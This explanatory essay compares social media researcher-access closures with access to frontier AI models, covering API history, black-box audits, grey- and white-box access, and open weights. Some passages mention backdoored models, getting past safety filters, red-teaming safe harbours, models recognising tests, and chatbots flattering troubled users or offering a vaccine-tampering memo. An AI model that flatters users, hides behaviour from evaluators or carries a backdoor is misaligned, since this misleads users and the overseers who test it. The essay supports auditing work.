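# How far the lessons of social media researcher access apply to frontier AI developers

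## How social media platforms closed access, and why AI developers might follow

Researcher access is how people outside a technology company study what the company has built. Disputes over it began with social media. During the 2010s, political scientists, sociologists and journalists collected posts, comments and shares from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit on a large scale, mostly through channels the companies provided, often for free. Between 2018 and 2024, the companies closed those channels, started charging for them, or required researchers to apply for access.

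Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now attract the same kind of attention as social media platforms. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Hundreds of millions of people use their systems, and outsiders test those systems for bias, security holes and dangerous advice. Much of this testing is independent research, meaning that the company does not employ or direct the researchers and cannot veto what they publish. Some of these researchers fear that AI developers will treat them as the platforms treated earlier researchers. Whether they are right depends on why the platforms acted as they did and whether the same causes apply to AI developers.

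### With permission and without

*AI Companies Threaten Independent Social Media Research* (McGrady, Zuckerman and Zheng, 2025) divides the ways researchers get data from platforms into two broad types, permissioned and un-permissioned. Companies grant permissioned access on application and on their own terms, usually as a key to an API (application programming interface), through which a researcher's program requests data directly from the company's database. Some of the terms are technical, such as a daily quota or a duty to delete raw data after a set number of days. Others affect the research itself, as when the company insists on approving each project or seeing the paper before publication. Researchers also can't be sure how complete the data is. TikTok staff told McGrady and colleagues that the company's research API covered only a subset of TikTok's data, which helps to explain an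 odd finding in the literature that well over half of all TikTok videos were posted on a Saturday.

Unpermissioned access means studying a platform without the company's approval. The same team did this with YouTube because they wanted a random sample of videos, which platform APIs seldom offer, and did not want to ask Google, YouTube's owner, to approve their projects. They scraped the site with yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos and their metadata. From their samples they estimated that YouTube held about 15 billion videos, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and that 2.62% of them were labeled "News & Politics". YouTube then blocked the computing cluster at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that the team relied on. Other unpermissioned methods include data donation, in which users hand over their own records, and the ordinary use of an account.

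A researcher who works without the company's permission avoids the application and the conditions attached to access, but the company still runs the servers and can block any researcher it notices.

### From open APIs to closed ones

*Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) dates the open period from about 2010 and calls it the "voluntary-API age". Platforms built their APIs mainly for commercial developers, whose apps helped the platforms grow, and research access was a by-product. Twitter's academic track, which gave verified scholars extra access, was an exception. Bruns, in *After the ‘APIcalypse’*, adds another motive for openness: when critics dismissed social media as idle chatter, platforms could point to scholarly work as evidence that they mattered.

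The arrangement lasted only as long as it suited the company. In 2011 Twitter forced the closure of TwapperKeeper, a service that gathered tweets by keyword and made the datasets public. Twitter was moving towards selling its data through a reseller, and one developer quoted by Bruns described the new attitude as "thanks for getting so many people interested in Twitter. Now get lost".

The major change came in 2018. On 17 March the *Guardian* published an investigation of Cambridge Analytica, a data analytics firm that had obtained Facebook data for political targeting through a personality-test app. The app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, was an academic at the University of Cambridge. On 4 April Facebook's chief technology officer published *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018). He put the number of people affected at up to 87 million and announced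 nine changes, which he said would better protect people's information. Apps lost access to the guest lists and wall posts of events, and to the member lists of groups. Any app had previously been able to read the posts and comments on any Facebook Page, but new access to the Pages API now required Facebook's approval.

The Pages API restrictions were a serious loss for researchers, who had used the API to collect public posts. According to Mimizuka and colleagues, researchers could no longer collect data systematically without violating Facebook's terms of service. Netvizz, a widely used research tool from the University of Amsterdam, had to undergo a new review and failed, and Facebook did not clarify why. The communication scholar Deen Freelon named the new period the "post-API age". *The Post-API Age of Social Media Data Access* (Freelon, Monzer and colleagues, 2024) calls the field's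 resulting condition "platform data precarity". In July 2018, Twitter followed with a registration process that required developers to explain in detail how they planned to use its data.

Facebook offered a substitute in April 2018, when it announced a partnership with Social Science One, which professors Gary King of Harvard and Nate Persily of Stanford founded as an intermediary between the company and researchers. Researchers would submit proposals, peer reviewers would judge them, and Facebook would supply the data. But under the call for proposals, applicants could not investigate the company's internal policies, decisions or product development. The two co-chairs could also reject a proposal that had passed peer review because of private knowledge about Facebook that they could not share.

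Facebook was slow to deliver the data. Social Science One announced a first release of about 32 million web links, with counts of how often people had shared them publicly, but this fell well short of the plan. In 2019 the funders gave Facebook until the end of September to provide the data. By then, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook receives deadline to provide researchers with data*, the company had acknowledged that some of what it promised would never arrive, citing privacy, security and the EU's data protection law. In December the European Advisory Committee of Social Science One complained of "eternal delays and barriers" and reported that funders had begun to withdraw. The full dataset reached researchers in February 2020, nearly two years after the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Unprecedented Facebook Data-Sharing Plan Takes Off After Privacy Delays*.

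The data Facebook gave researchers was also wrong. Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, reported that it covered only about half of Facebook's American users, those who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. Mimizuka and colleagues attributed the gap to production errors, and there is no need to assume it was deliberate. But researchers had been publishing from the data for two years, and they had little to check it against because they had no other source for the same information.

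Meanwhile, in 2019, Facebook gave more academics access to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook had bought CrowdTangle in 2016. The tool left out smaller pages and groups, but journalists and researchers around the world came to depend on it.

The next closures came from changes in the business. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and in 2023 the company, soon renamed X, ended free use of its API, including the academic track. The new prices ran from $100 a month for 10,000 tweets to $5,000 a month for a million. TrISMA, an Australian project, had once followed the public activity of 3.7 million accounts. The $5,000 tier would have given it about one tweet a month for every four accounts. The damage was widespread because so much of the field relied on Twitter. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) cites a review of ten leading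 journals, which found that nearly half of the platform studies from 2017 to 2021 used Twitter data alone. Researchers preferred Twitter more because its data was easy to get than because of its size.

Reddit restricted its free API in 2023 by adding charges and rate limits. Its executives cited AI companies, which had been taking Reddit posts to train their models, and Reddit later disclosed that it had licensed its data to Google. The new rules also applied to researchers who had not trained models on its posts. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut down CrowdTangle. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is harder for some journalists and civil society groups to access. In a survey of more than 100 researchers that year, over half said they had abandoned projects because they lacked data.

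### The argument for a repeat

Critics of the platforms have explained this history in several ways, and some of their explanations apply equally to a company that sells an AI model. Together, those explanations form an argument with four premises. The numbered version is a reconstruction, because none of the researchers who made parts of the argument states all of it.

1. The company controls the point through which research must pass.
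2. Findings can cost the company more than they benefit it.
3. No law obliges the company to keep access open.
4. An acceptable reason for closing is at hand.

Therefore access will narrow when findings hurt, or when the needs of the business change.

Unlike researchers in most other fields, those who study social media depend on the companies they study, because the data sit on the companies' machines. Bundtzen and Schwieter's *Access to Social Media Data for Public Interest Research* quotes Philipp Lorenz-Spreen of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, who observed that nobody depends on the oil industry to measure carbon dioxide, whereas anyone who wants to measure polarisation on Facebook depends on Facebook. Outsiders can get some data by scraping, but only the platform can change the pages they scrape. In early 2019 Facebook changed the code of its web pages so that news organisation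 ProPublica's browser plugin, which recorded the advertisements its users saw, could no longer tell advertisements from other content. ProPublica updated the plugin, Facebook changed the code again, and so on.

Over time, platforms had less to gain from academic research and more to lose. Early studies made them look good by documenting how much people used them for news, politics and emergencies. After 2016 scholars turned to disinformation, abuse and hate speech, and to the platforms' part in spreading them. By 2018 Justin Littman of Stanford, whom Bruns quotes, thought that companies plainly saw academic research as a liability. He reasoned that it might do society a great deal of good, but not the company, and that refusing was easier than working out how to handle it properly. King and Persily, who were trying to make cooperation work, conceded that few companies would help with research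 meant solely to evaluate their own conduct. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls this a "perverse incentive", because a company that restricts research may also reduce scrutiny.

This premise transfers least easily. A study of hate speech on Facebook gives Facebook bad publicity and perhaps some help with moderation. A researcher who finds a way past an AI model's safeguards also gives its developer bad publicity, but lets the developer fix the flaw before someone with worse intentions finds it. Bruns grants that even at the platforms, technical staff wanted better methods against spam and abuse, while leadership feared embarrassment. A larger share of outside research may well be useful to AI developers, and having faults found for free gives them some reason to keep access open.

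When the platforms were closing their APIs, they had no legal duty to give researchers access, so they could change or end it at will. The foundations that funded Social Science One had no claim on Facebook's data. They could only threaten to withdraw their own money, which put no pressure on Facebook. The EU has since adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to give researchers data, but the United States has no equivalent law.

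The platforms had real reasons for closing access. Facebook cited privacy in 2018, and later cited data protection law when it fell behind in supplying data to Social Science One. Reddit cited AI companies in 2023. Tens of millions of people had lost control of their Facebook data, and AI companies were scraping platforms. But the restrictions did not always address the stated problem. Kogan had obtained his data through Facebook Login, which lets people sign in to an app with their Facebook account. Facebook tightened Facebook Login, but it also restricted the Pages API, which provided access to public posts by people and organisations. Bruns (2026), in *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse*, calls the Cambridge Analytica scandal a "convenient excuse". The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that concern for privacy can look disingenuous in companies that make money from the same data.

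The argument holds even if companies act in good faith. It requires only that a company have a reason for closing access that the public, regulators and the press will accept, so that closing does the company little harm. A company can close an API out of sincere worry or on a pretext, and researchers lose the same access either way.

The four premises describe a company that can close access, has some motive to do so, faces no law against it, and can offer a respectable justification. Such a company may still keep access open for a long time. All four premises more or less held for Facebook in 2019, when it opened CrowdTangle to more academics, and for Twitter during the years when it courted scholars. The premises therefore don't predict that a company will close access, but they do support the claim that access is fragile, because very little will stop the company if something prompts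 it to close access.

Changes in business needs are the easier of the two triggers to document. Twitter squeezed out TwapperKeeper as it began to sell its data and ended free access under a new owner, and Reddit restricted its API and then licensed its data. It is harder to show that platforms narrowed access because researchers' findings hurt them. The evidence consists of incentives, timing and a few individual cases, such as the ProPublica plugin and Facebook's decision in August 2021 to cut off a New York University team that was preparing an unwelcome study of misinformation. Bruns describes his reading of Facebook's motives as "openly cynical", though he thinks the company's conduct justifies it. The commercial trigger alone is still reason to expect AI developers to restrict access at some point, but the risk would then come with a change of owner, pricing or strategy rather than after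 an embarrassing paper.

### Who applies the argument to AI

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct warning that AI companies "could emulate the transparency and accountability challenges with social media platforms". Its 23 authors do evaluation and red teaming themselves, and by red teaming they mean probing a released AI system for flaws as an adversary would. They argue that limiting access lets a company avoid alarming headlines, bad publicity and lawsuits, at the public's expense. A subsection titled "Avoiding the Fate of Social Media Platforms" describes how platforms used their terms of service to keep researchers away from publicly posted data, and how account suspensions and legal threats discouraged those who remained. Drawing on an earlier proposal for social media, they propose that AI companies promise not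 to suspend or sue researchers who act in good faith.

They think AI developers are in a stronger position than social media platforms, for two reasons. People generally need an account to use a prominent model, unlike a search engine, so the company knows who is asking and can turn that person away. A model's outputs are also not publicly visible, unlike posts on many social media platforms. They write that together these facts give developers "comparatively greater control over who accesses their systems", which could make gatekeeping worse.

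Scraping worked on social media because researchers could use programs to collect public posts. Researchers cannot scrape other people's conversations with a chatbot. They can study their own conversations with it, but these only show how the model answers them. To learn what other people ask and what answers they get, researchers need records from the users or the company. The methods that let platform research continue after 2018 without the companies' permission are therefore only partly available for AI.

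When Longpre and colleagues wrote in March 2024, they had some evidence that AI developers had already begun to follow this pattern. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or explanation. Some ran researcher access programmes, but outsiders had the strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped, and that applicants without connections might never get a reply. Longpre and colleagues attribute these impressions to informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so the evidence is anecdotal. They also acknowledge that the companies may have had a backlog of applications and few staff to read them.

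*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude with platforms such as Facebook and X on 21 features. Her table lists 12 as shared, including recording what users do, moderating content, and hiding how they reach decisions. They differ on the other nine. For instance, a chatbot converses with the user itself, while a platform connects people with one another. Appel calls the analogy imperfect but useful, and judges that most of the differences are "differences in degree, and not differences in kind when it comes to regulation".

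She draws on the weaknesses of the platforms' research programmes to list what an AI company's programme would need: enough staff and money, lasting API access, permission to publish, data retention rules that academics can work with, and good documentation. She does not predict that AI developers will close access, and her recommendations do not depend on it. Her comparison therefore only partly supports the argument that AI developers might follow the platforms. It suggests that the two kinds of company pose similar problems for outsiders, but does not show that they will behave alike.

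### What a good analogy has to share

The closure of researcher access by social media companies is good reason to expect the same from AI developers if the mechanism that caused it is also present at AI developers, even if the two kinds of company differ in other ways. The fact that both are technology companies provides very little support for the prediction, because the same argument would apply equally to a printer manufacturer.

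Google owns YouTube, which blocked the Amherst team's computers, and is also a frontier AI developer, but it will not necessarily block researchers who put questions to its AI models. McGrady and colleagues suggest that a platform would resent scrapers because it pays for the bandwidth while other companies train on its videos without asking or paying. A researcher who pays for access to an AI model does not impose that kind of cost. Appel observes that most social media companies live on advertising, while the prominent AI companies have leaned towards subscriptions. This changes the incentive to restrict access, because a scholar collecting posts brought Facebook no revenue, while a scholar collecting answers from a company that charges for them is a customer.

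AI companies helped cause the platforms' closures. Mimizuka and colleagues explain that language models improve with more training data, so the rise of these models made users' posts valuable and platforms more careful about giving them away. But AI companies' demand for data doesn't show how they will handle access to their own systems.

Appel's 21 features can be sorted the same way, by whether they affect researcher access. One that doesn't is that a chatbot gives one answer at a time while a social media feed scrolls endlessly. The visibility of moderation matters a good deal more, because a chatbot's moderation mostly happens out of sight. When a platform deletes a post, its author and readers can notice that it is gone. A model that its developer has trained to avoid a subject may simply say something else, and an outsider would have to test it systematically to find out. Restrictions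 on testing would therefore hide more than the equivalent restrictions hid on Facebook.

The analogy with social media can hold for one study of an AI system and fail for another study of the same system. Platforms' usual reason for refusing access was privacy, which had force because the data consisted of what people had written, liked and shared. Privacy gives an AI developer almost no reason to refuse a researcher who types questions into a model and records the replies, since the researcher is the only user involved. It is a strong reason to refuse a request for records of other people's conversations with the model, probably stronger than it ever was for public posts, because people tell chatbots things that they would not put on a Facebook Page.

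## Studying an AI model by querying it

The argument that researcher access to AI will repeat the history of access to social media depends on the premise that research must go through a channel the company controls. The strongest objection to this premise is that anyone who can open a chatbot account can experiment on the product itself, without submitting a proposal or waiting for an API key.

Researchers studying a social media platform mostly observe. They collect what other people have posted, or they set up a test account and record what the platform shows it. A test account comes close to an experiment, but the researcher doesn't control the posts in its feed, which other people write and which keep changing. A researcher who queries a chatbot writes the question herself. She can send two versions of a message that differ by one word. A chatbot's answers to the same message vary, so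 she has to send each version enough times to rule out chance, but she can then attribute any difference in the answers to that word.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, similarly argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which allows an auditor only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. It also argues that AI systems suit such audits because auditors can easily query them repeatedly.

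### What outsiders have found with ordinary accounts

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that gives health advice, including how soon to see a doctor. Two days later a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, was querying it through the web interface, and by 11 January the team had 960 answers. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* less than seven weeks after the launch. By contrast, the researchers at Social Science One waited nearly two years for Facebook's full dataset.

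To test ChatGPT Health, clinicians wrote 30 medical cases in two versions each, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values. The team sent each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned a friend's mistaken opinion ("My friend said it's nothing serious"), and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of transport. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Four vignettes were unambiguous emergencies. In 33 of the 64 answers to these (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. An asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke, it made no such mistake in 128 answers.

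Changing one thing at a time also exposed a fault in a safeguard. ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to a suicide hotline. The banner appeared with all 16 answers when a 27-year-old patient said they had thought about taking a lot of pills, but with none when the same message included normal laboratory results. Testing Facebook's safeguards this way would have meant repeatedly posting such messages from invented accounts, where other people might see them.

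The 52% figure is less secure than the banner finding. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that it rests on four vignettes, and that the prompt forced the tool to pick a letter and barred it from asking questions. They ran the published vignettes, without the variants, on six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models underestimated the four emergencies in 17% of answers. When the team rewrote the cases as a patient might put them and let the models answer freely, the models underestimated them in 50% of answers, although every one of those answers advised care on the same day and counted as a failure only because it fell short of "emergency department now". The rate evidently depends heavily on how the researcher asks and scores. The team could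 not test ChatGPT Health itself, because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. Even so, they were able to check another outside group's work, and neither group needed OpenAI's agreement.

In a larger test, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and others to put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Gemini, Google's assistant, had such problems in 76% of its answers, twice the rate of the next worst, mostly because its sources were missing or did not support its claims. The broadcasters have a stake in the outcome because they want AI companies to credit and link to their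 work. They also told each assistant to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. But Google had no say over the questions or the publication, whereas it had been able to block the Amherst team's computers from YouTube.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined how ChatGPT responds to someone who is losing touch with reality. A second AI model played the user in 14 scenarios, including vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. To test the app, research assistants pasted messages between the two models by hand for 20 turns and graded every reply. The older ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5. In one conversation, ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vaccine vials. ChatGPT-5 still flattered the user almost once a turn.

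### How many queries a rare failure takes

These flaws were common. At a failure rate of 45%, a researcher who asks six questions has a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. Rare failures are much harder to find, and they matter because so many people use the products. ChatGPT alone receives billions of prompts a day, and a failure that affects one in 10,000 answers would occur 100,000 times per billion prompts.

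Suppose a chatbot fails at that rate. The chance that a single answer is fine is 0.9999, and the chance that *n* independent answers are all fine is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the researcher needs the chance of seeing none to fall to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

The number of independent answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once is about three divided by the failure rate. A researcher who has found no failures can use the same approximation to estimate how common they could still be. If ChatGPT Health had never made a particular mistake in 960 independent answers, it might still make that mistake once in every 320. If the 56 conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran had all been with one version of ChatGPT, they would have had a 95% chance of catching a behavior only if it occurred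 in at least about one conversation in 20.

Price is the first obstacle. At one cent per answer, 30,000 answers cost $300, which a student could probably afford. At a dollar each, which is conceivable if every query sets the model a long task, they cost $30,000. That many answers give a researcher only a good chance of seeing the failure once. Estimating its rate to within roughly 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about a million queries, which would cost $10,000 at the lower price or $1 million at the higher one.

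Rate limits make large studies slow. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) wrote software to query chatbots through their web pages. They capped it at 150 queries every three hours to respect the companies' limits and avoid detection as a bot. At that pace, running continuously, 30,000 queries take 25 days and a million take more than two years. If a company suspends a researcher's account after 10,000 queries, there is a 63% chance that she has already seen a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. If she has not seen it, she can say only that it probably happens less than once in 3,300 answers.

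Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing prompts that are likely to cause failures, as the Mount Sinai team did with emergencies. But the failure rate they measure applies only to those prompts. Estimating how often the failure occurs in real use requires records of what people ask.

### What the answers don't reveal

Some faults will not show up however many queries an auditor runs. A model may have a backdoor, for example, which makes it behave normally until the input contains a particular trigger. The calculation above assumes that failures turn up at random, and the failures a backdoor causes do not. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early and influential statement of this problem. It compares a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its source code, and distinguishes black-box access from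 three deeper kinds.

| Access | What the researcher gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, attempts to get past safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise estimates of how likely an answer is |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Searching for dormant capabilities, tracing behaviour to its mechanism |
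| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, the company's own test results | Tracing faults to data or design decisions |

Weights are the numbers set during training, and activations are the values the model computes from them when processing an input. Gradients measure how the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly.

If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, an outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, whether its developer trained it to decline, or whether a separate filter blocked the answer. If the filter is the only thing withholding the instructions, anyone who gets past it can obtain them. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access doesn't let an auditor study such filters apart from the rest of the system. Further training can settle whether the model has the knowledge, because it can bring out abilities the model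 does not normally display. A developer who knows the test questions might also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Researchers who can only query a model also cannot see its training data. A high score on a medical exam is weaker evidence of ability if the questions were in that data, and the model's answers alone seldom prove that they were.

Grey-box access would shrink the sample-size problem. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the chance of that exact answer. A researcher who can read those probabilities could find out from a single query that an answer has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing, if she has thought of its wording in advance.

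*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into three levels that companies and outside evaluators could refer to in an agreement. The lowest, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information about the model. AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information, and might suit a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for example when a release decision depends on the result. Even black-box access, as the paper defines it, goes beyond a customer's account, because it can include a version of the model without safety training or the ability to switch off its filters. All three levels require the company's agreement. Without it, outsiders can examine the internals only of models whose weights the developer has published.

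### The API and the app

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box audit results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor queries the system that people use. Most researchers query the API because it is easy to automate, whereas the public uses an app, in which the company puts hidden instructions, filters and other software between the user and the model.

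Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to the app and the API within seconds of each other, for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Across nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of common sense, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API. The ranking of two Anthropic models also changed on that test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored five points higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API but slightly lower in the app. The team tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour by adding publicly circulated copies of their hidden instructions, but the average gap hardly changed. They acknowledge that the companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the app, so some of the gap may come from comparing two different models.

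The gap can be far larger in long conversations. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred the troubled user to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. With ChatGPT-5, the app did worse than the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which compares models' scores on psychological questionnaires, also reports less hostility through the API than in the app. Because the direction of the gap varies, researchers can't simply apply a correction to API results.

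This weakens the objection to the first premise. Thousands of queries are easiest to run through the API, but the results may not describe the app, which is the actual product. Wang and colleagues warn that the app's terms of service may restrict the automated browsing their method relied on. Pasting messages by hand, as the Princeton assistants did, avoids that problem but produces a very small sample.

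### Updates and retired models

Developers keep changing a model after its release. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) described how they regularly train models further and revise safeguards. Developers make many of these changes without announcing them. In mid-August 2025, the original run of SpiralBench, the test the Princeton team adapted, recorded about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from ChatGPT-5 through the API. When the team used the same 14 opening prompts with the same API model in early October, the proportions had roughly reversed.

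A dated measurement records what people were using at the time, even if the product later changes, and repeated measurements can show whether it is improving. The BBC ran its news test twice, and the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. In its press release, the EBU (2025) called for ongoing independent monitoring for this reason. Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the product can change so much the next day.

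Replication suffers more, because a second team that gets a different result can't easily tell whether the first team made a mistake or the company changed the model. The API model in the Princeton test was called gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that may not refer to a fixed version. Other names include a date, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, so researchers can specify which version they tested. But once the company retires that version, outsiders can reanalyse answers they saved but can't ask it anything new. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have stable access to a model even after newer versions replace it.

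### Test awareness and unreleased models

A model may also behave differently for researchers than for customers because the researchers' input looks like a test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite earlier work that found such changes, and their description of the Mount Sinai vignettes shows how a model might recognise one. Unlike most messages from frightened people, the vignettes give exact symptom durations and tidy histories, and half include vital signs or laboratory values with reference ranges. The team's own experiments measured the effect of the format, but not how much of that effect came from a model recognising a test.

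Test detection is most dangerous when results are reassuring, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would also get good results. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it had measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can write more natural prompts, but they have few real conversations to copy from, and they can't tell from the answers alone whether the model still detected a test. Looking at the model's activations might help, but that again requires the company's permission unless the weights are public.

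Researchers can't use an ordinary account to study a model before its release, even though the company may already be testing it or using it internally. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who must wait for the release can't detect a dangerous capability in time to influence the decision to release it. Companies do give some evaluators earlier access, but the companies set the schedule. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a longer evaluation period, however, the developer may alter the model and release a version different from the one the evaluators saw.

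### Which questions need the company's consent

An outsider can study how a released product responds to messages she can write herself without prior approval, as long as the failure she is studying is fairly common. Examples include bad medical advice, invented news sources, flattery and unequal treatment of different users. This research is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, so the company may not learn of it until publication. But tests of whether a model will help with a cyberattack look like misuse to the company, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) notes that many AI companies block certain requests. The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form for released products, since the company can stop research it notices but can't choose the projects.

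The premise holds almost entirely for questions about why a closed model behaves as it does, what it could do without its safeguards, and what its developer trained it on. The same is true of rerunning a test on a version the company has withdrawn, and of any test on an unreleased model. Much research on catastrophic risk falls into this group, because its purpose is to find dangerous capabilities before the public can use them.

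## Models whose weights can be downloaded

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, an option that researchers studying Facebook did not have. Researchers then need no permission for many things that a closed model's developer can refuse, such as reading the model's activations or training it further. If enough good models were released this way, researchers could stop worrying about the access policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

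### What a researcher can do with a copy

A downloaded copy of a model stays the same, while companies keep changing the models behind their chat services. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether a number is prime, on which their performance varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available. If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone who had saved them could rerun the test today.

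A researcher with a copy of a model can also see the probability it assigns to words it would probably never write. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something to replace it. "Leaves" would be an unusual next word, but it makes physical sense, while "water" does not. The researcher can check directly whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since the early GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that has offered probabilities for words the researcher chooses.

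The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses open weights for some of its own safety research. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes them as a dependable base that providers can't change or withdraw. It adds that a developer can monitor or ban users only while it controls access to the model. This worries AISI because criminals can download the same files, but it also means a researcher has no account for the developer to suspend.

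The weights rarely come with the training data, though a few models made for research, such as OLMo and Pythia, do include it.

The largest models are also hard to run. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, which take up about 1.6 terabytes at the common size of two bytes each. Meta says the model can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Researchers without such machines can rent an open model from a hosting company, or use the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American facility that lets researchers examine the internals of widely used open models for free. A hosting company can close a researcher's account too, but the researcher can then rent the same model elsewhere.

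### What a licence can take back

Most researchers who download a model accept a licence, which the developer may be able to end. Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* allows Meta to end the licence if the user breaches any term, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. The licence also ends if the user files certain kinds of lawsuit. Meta kept the same termination clause for Llama 3.2.

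The Llama 2 licence gives researchers more legal protection than platform APIs did, because Meta can terminate the licence only for a breach, whereas Twitter could end free access whenever it chose. The practical difference is larger. YouTube could block the Amherst team's computers without the team's cooperation. If Meta terminated a researcher's licence, the model files would stay on her disk and still work, so Meta would have to persuade her to delete them or take her to court.

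Terminating a researcher's licence could still end her project. Her university's lawyers would probably tell her to comply, and she might not be able to give her copy of the weights to a team that wanted to check her results. But other researchers' licences would remain valid, so a different team could do the same study.

Licence terms matter most to researchers who test a model's safeguards. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a legal safe harbour, and use legal language or technical obstacles against good-faith tests of their safeguards. Under a licence like Llama 2's, the developer could terminate the licence of a researcher who broke a term against such tests.

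Other licences are looser. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes models under licences such as the MIT licence, which is a few paragraphs long and has no termination clause. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that academics can use Meta's new model for free, but that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement to offer it through an API. This could leave academics with fewer companies to rent the model from.

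### The nearest thing platforms had

Researchers kept copies of platform data as well. Pushshift, an independent project, collected Reddit's posts and comments for years and published them as files. Reddit cut off the project's access in 2023, but copies of the files still circulate. Twitter was stricter about redistribution. Its rules generally let researchers share large collections only as lists of tweet ID numbers, so recipients had to request the text from Twitter's API. The API did not return deleted tweets, and after 2023 Twitter charged for the requests.

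A researcher who has a model's weights can run experiments by changing the input or the model itself and comparing the results. Even a complete archive of platform data doesn't allow this, because it only records what people did, not what they would have seen if Facebook had ranked posts differently. The platform equivalent of having the weights would be a working copy of the ranking system. In 2023 Twitter published much of the code for its recommendation system, but without the trained models or the users' data, so outsiders could read the code but not reproduce people's feeds.

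Open social networks come closer in one respect, since anyone can run a Mastodon server and researchers can read a continuous stream of Bluesky's public posts without applying. But these networks have far fewer users than Facebook and different ways of choosing which posts to show, so findings about Mastodon may not hold for Facebook.

### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

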